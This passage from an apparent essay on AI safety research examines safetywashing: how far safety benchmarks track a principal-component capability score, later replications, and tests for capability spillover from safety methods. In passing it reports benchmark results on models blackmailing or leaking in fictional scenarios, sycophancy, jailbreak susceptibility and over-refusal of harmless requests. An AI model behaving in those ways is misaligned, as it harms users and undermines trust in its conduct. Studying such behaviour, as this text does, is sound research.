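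*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), a paper on testing whether a model's answers agree with one another, also has a completed sheet. Asked how the work favours safety, the researchers replied that they had intentionally removed all capability ideas from the paper. This is closer to the secrecy Soares recommended than to disclosure. It keeps the ideas from spreading but also prevents readers from judging how important they were.

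### Turning many benchmarks into one capability score

A developer can train a larger model, get a better score on a safety benchmark and present this as progress on safety, a practice known as safetywashing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to find out which benchmarks permit it. Their calculation has three steps:

1. They test a set of models on several capability benchmarks and put the scores in a matrix B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
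2. They find the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is then (B · PC₁)ᵢ, the weighted sum of its rescaled results.
3. They rank the models by capability score and by a safety benchmark on which higher always means safer, then calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

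Here is an invented example with four models and two capability benchmarks, which both get a weight of about 0.71.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Safety test P | Safety test Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.93 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 50 | −0.12 | 55 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0.12 | 65 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 1.93 | 60 | 50 |

Test P ranks the models in almost the same order as capability does, with a correlation of 0.8. The correlation between test Q and capability is −0.4. A developer could expect to score better on P simply by building a more capable model, but probably not on Q.

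Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, to analyse 26 chat models and 27 base models separately. All the models have downloadable weights and between 0.5 and 180 billion parameters. The first principal component accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models, so a single score captures most of the differences but loses some information.

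### Which safety measures followed capability

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The table shows some of the results for chat models. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Safety measure | What a better score means | Correlation with capability |
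|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safety training | −0.31 |
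| MACHIAVELLI | Less ruthless behaviour in adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Knowing less that would help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Measures of what a model knows tended to rise with capability, while several measures of how it tends to behave did not. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, because plausible arguments had often been wrong. For example, people had defended research on adversarial inputs as a whole as separate from capability work. But scores on ANLI, an older set of deliberately difficult language questions, had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks had a negative correlation.

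These results help explain two of the earlier cases. Google tested its steering vectors for Gemini on TruthfulQA, so it was trying to improve something that more capable models already did better. If people generally prefer the answers of more capable models, the safety purpose of preference optimisation is hard to separate from its commercial purpose.

Two measures of the same property can differ widely in how strongly they correlate with capability. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds a second term to the squared calibration error, and this term shrinks as accuracy rises. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has a calibration error of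 zero and a second term of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time also has a calibration error of zero, but its second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a much better (lower) Brier score. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but object to using it to compare different models.

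### Results from newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* are far behind today's best, but later studies address some of the same questions. A single capability score still seems reasonable, since *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) recommends calculating such a score with factor analysis rather than principal components, because a principal component also includes noise specific to each benchmark.

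The closest replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?* by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026). They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability by averaging scores on MMLU and GPQA, a difficult science test. They later added newer models to two of the three comparisons below.

| Outcome | Correlation, 20–21 models | Correlation, 40–41 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | 0.60 | not tested |
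| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

More knowledgeable models were better at the tasks but not consistently safer. The changes between the two groups of models could be due to chance, so neither safety correlation is firmly established. Models with similar knowledge scores often differed in safety depending on which company made them.

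Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can be very misleading. Among their first seven models, those that refused more harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

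*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and a low tendency towards dangerous behaviour. It measures capability by rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the same leaderboard that Ren and colleagues had treated as a measure of alignment.

Safety is harder than capability to reduce to one number. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the differences in their scores, while three explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a method could raise one safety score and lower another without changing capability.

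### Why a correlation across models is not enough

A correlation between safety and capability scores across models is a property of the safety benchmark, so it does not show whether a particular safety method makes a model more capable. More capable models were usually trained with more computation and better data, which could raise both scores even if the method did nothing for capability. A method can also raise the score on a benchmark that correlates with capability without making the model more capable. For example, Google's steering vectors raised Gemini's TruthfulQA scores but lowered its MMLU scores when it reasoned step by step.

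It would also be a mistake to infer from a negative correlation that a safety method can't improve capability. Jailbreak resistance was negatively correlated with capability among the models Ren studied, but a new defence could still happen to improve reasoning. The correlation would not reveal this, because it describes models built without that defence.

Changing the method while keeping the model the same is more informative. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) introduced a test of honesty that separates lying from being mistaken by checking whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering raised the share of honest answers on this test from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% in Llama-3.3-70B. Since only the steering changed, we can credit it with the improvement. The same comparison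 on mathematics or coding would measure a gain in capability.

Ren and colleagues also leave out interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their test therefore provides little evidence about the cases that began with induction heads or thought anchors. Even a controlled comparison can't measure this kind of influence, because the induction-heads study gave H3's designers an idea for a test rather than a method that could be switched on or off.

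### What a direct test would need

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended that researchers measure a method's effect on its safety goal and on something that goes with general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. The mistakes and disputes in the earlier cases suggest five requirements for applying this to language models:

- **The same model with the method on and off.** The prompt and the way of choosing tokens should also stay the same. For two models in the steering experiments, always choosing the most probable token was worth about 10 points by itself.
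- **A meaningless version of the method.** A random vector or random reward can sometimes produce part of the gain.
- **Several model sizes.** A gain that shrinks as models grow may disappear at the frontier.
- **A rival of equal cost.** The developer could have spent the same money on longer training, a better prompt or more attempts at each question. The cost of developing the method should count too, as Matlin and colleagues propose for data attribution.
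- **New tasks and limits set in advance.** Matlin and colleagues want researchers to decide beforehand how far safety and other abilities may fall, so that a gain in one skill cannot excuse an unacceptable loss elsewhere.

Suppose that a group develops a way to make models notice false assumptions in a question, and that it adds 10% to the cost of training. The group trains four sizes of model with the method, without it, and with 10% more ordinary training instead. These are invented scores on a general reasoning test:

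| Model size (parameters) | No method | 10% more ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30 | 32 | 36 |
| 4 billion | 45 | 47 | 50 |
| 14 billion | 60 | 62 | 63 |
| 32 billion | 70 | 72 | 72 |

A paper that covered only the smallest model could truthfully report a six-point gain, but the gain over ordinary training is 4 points at the smallest size, 3 and 1 at the next two sizes, and zero at the largest. The group could publish with little worry about making frontier models more capable, although the method would still help people who train small models. If the last column had been 36, 52, 68 and 79, the advantage over ordinary training would grow with size, and the group would have good reason to seek advice before publishing.

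Detecting differences this small requires large tests. If a model gets 70% of 500 questions right, the standard error of its score is about 2 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3. Reducing the error of the difference to half a point would take roughly 17,000 questions, or somewhat fewer if both versions answer the same ones. Many of the reasoning results in the earlier cases come from MATH500, which has 500 problems, so a gain of a point or two on that test alone would be weak evidence of improvement.

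Some of the earlier work met several of these requirements. The MATES study counted all of the computation, but its larger model had only a billion parameters. Google's steering project compared its method with standard alternatives on a frontier model family. Outsiders with enough computing power can now run tests on very large open-weight models, but only the developers of the best closed models can run them on those models.

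### What the case papers disclose

The papers behind the main cases differ in how they present possible gains:

- Fu and colleagues set out to make language models faster on long text, so the capability gain from H3 was the purpose of the work.
- Rafailov and colleagues present DPO's lower computing needs, and the wider access to preference training that would follow, as benefits.
- Venhoff and colleagues mention more efficient development of reasoning models as an implication of their steering results.
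- Prasad and colleagues suggest using the approach in *Features as Rewards* to make code and reasoning less wordy without losing performance.
- Xia and colleagues offer LESS as a way to train a model in a chosen skill with a small part of the available data.
- Matlin and colleagues name two kinds of misuse, the poisoning of training data and the concentration of harmful skills in a model. Faster progress at the frontier is not among the risks they discuss.

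The first five disclose a possible gain by presenting it as an advantage. Readers learn what the method might do, but they don't get the comparison of benefit and harm that Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for. The risks in Matlin's paper require someone with bad intentions, but a developer who used the same method to train a better general model faster would be using it as intended.

Conference rules do little to change this. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a checklist that covers possible harm to society, and its guidance tells authors to mention any direct path to harm, such as the use of better image generators for disinformation. But they need not mention that a general training algorithm could let people build a harmful model sooner, which exempts most of the spillover in the earlier cases. ICML, where LESS appeared in 2024, required an impact statement that year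 but offered a stock sentence for papers whose authors felt no consequences had to be highlighted.

Funding can also discourage candour. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants, and that people often accept a paper as safety research because of who wrote it. A funder could ask applicants to predict a method's effect on a few capability tests and to report the measured effect when the project ends. The tests would cost little for methods that researchers already test on small open models, and the funder would gradually learn how accurate such predictions are.
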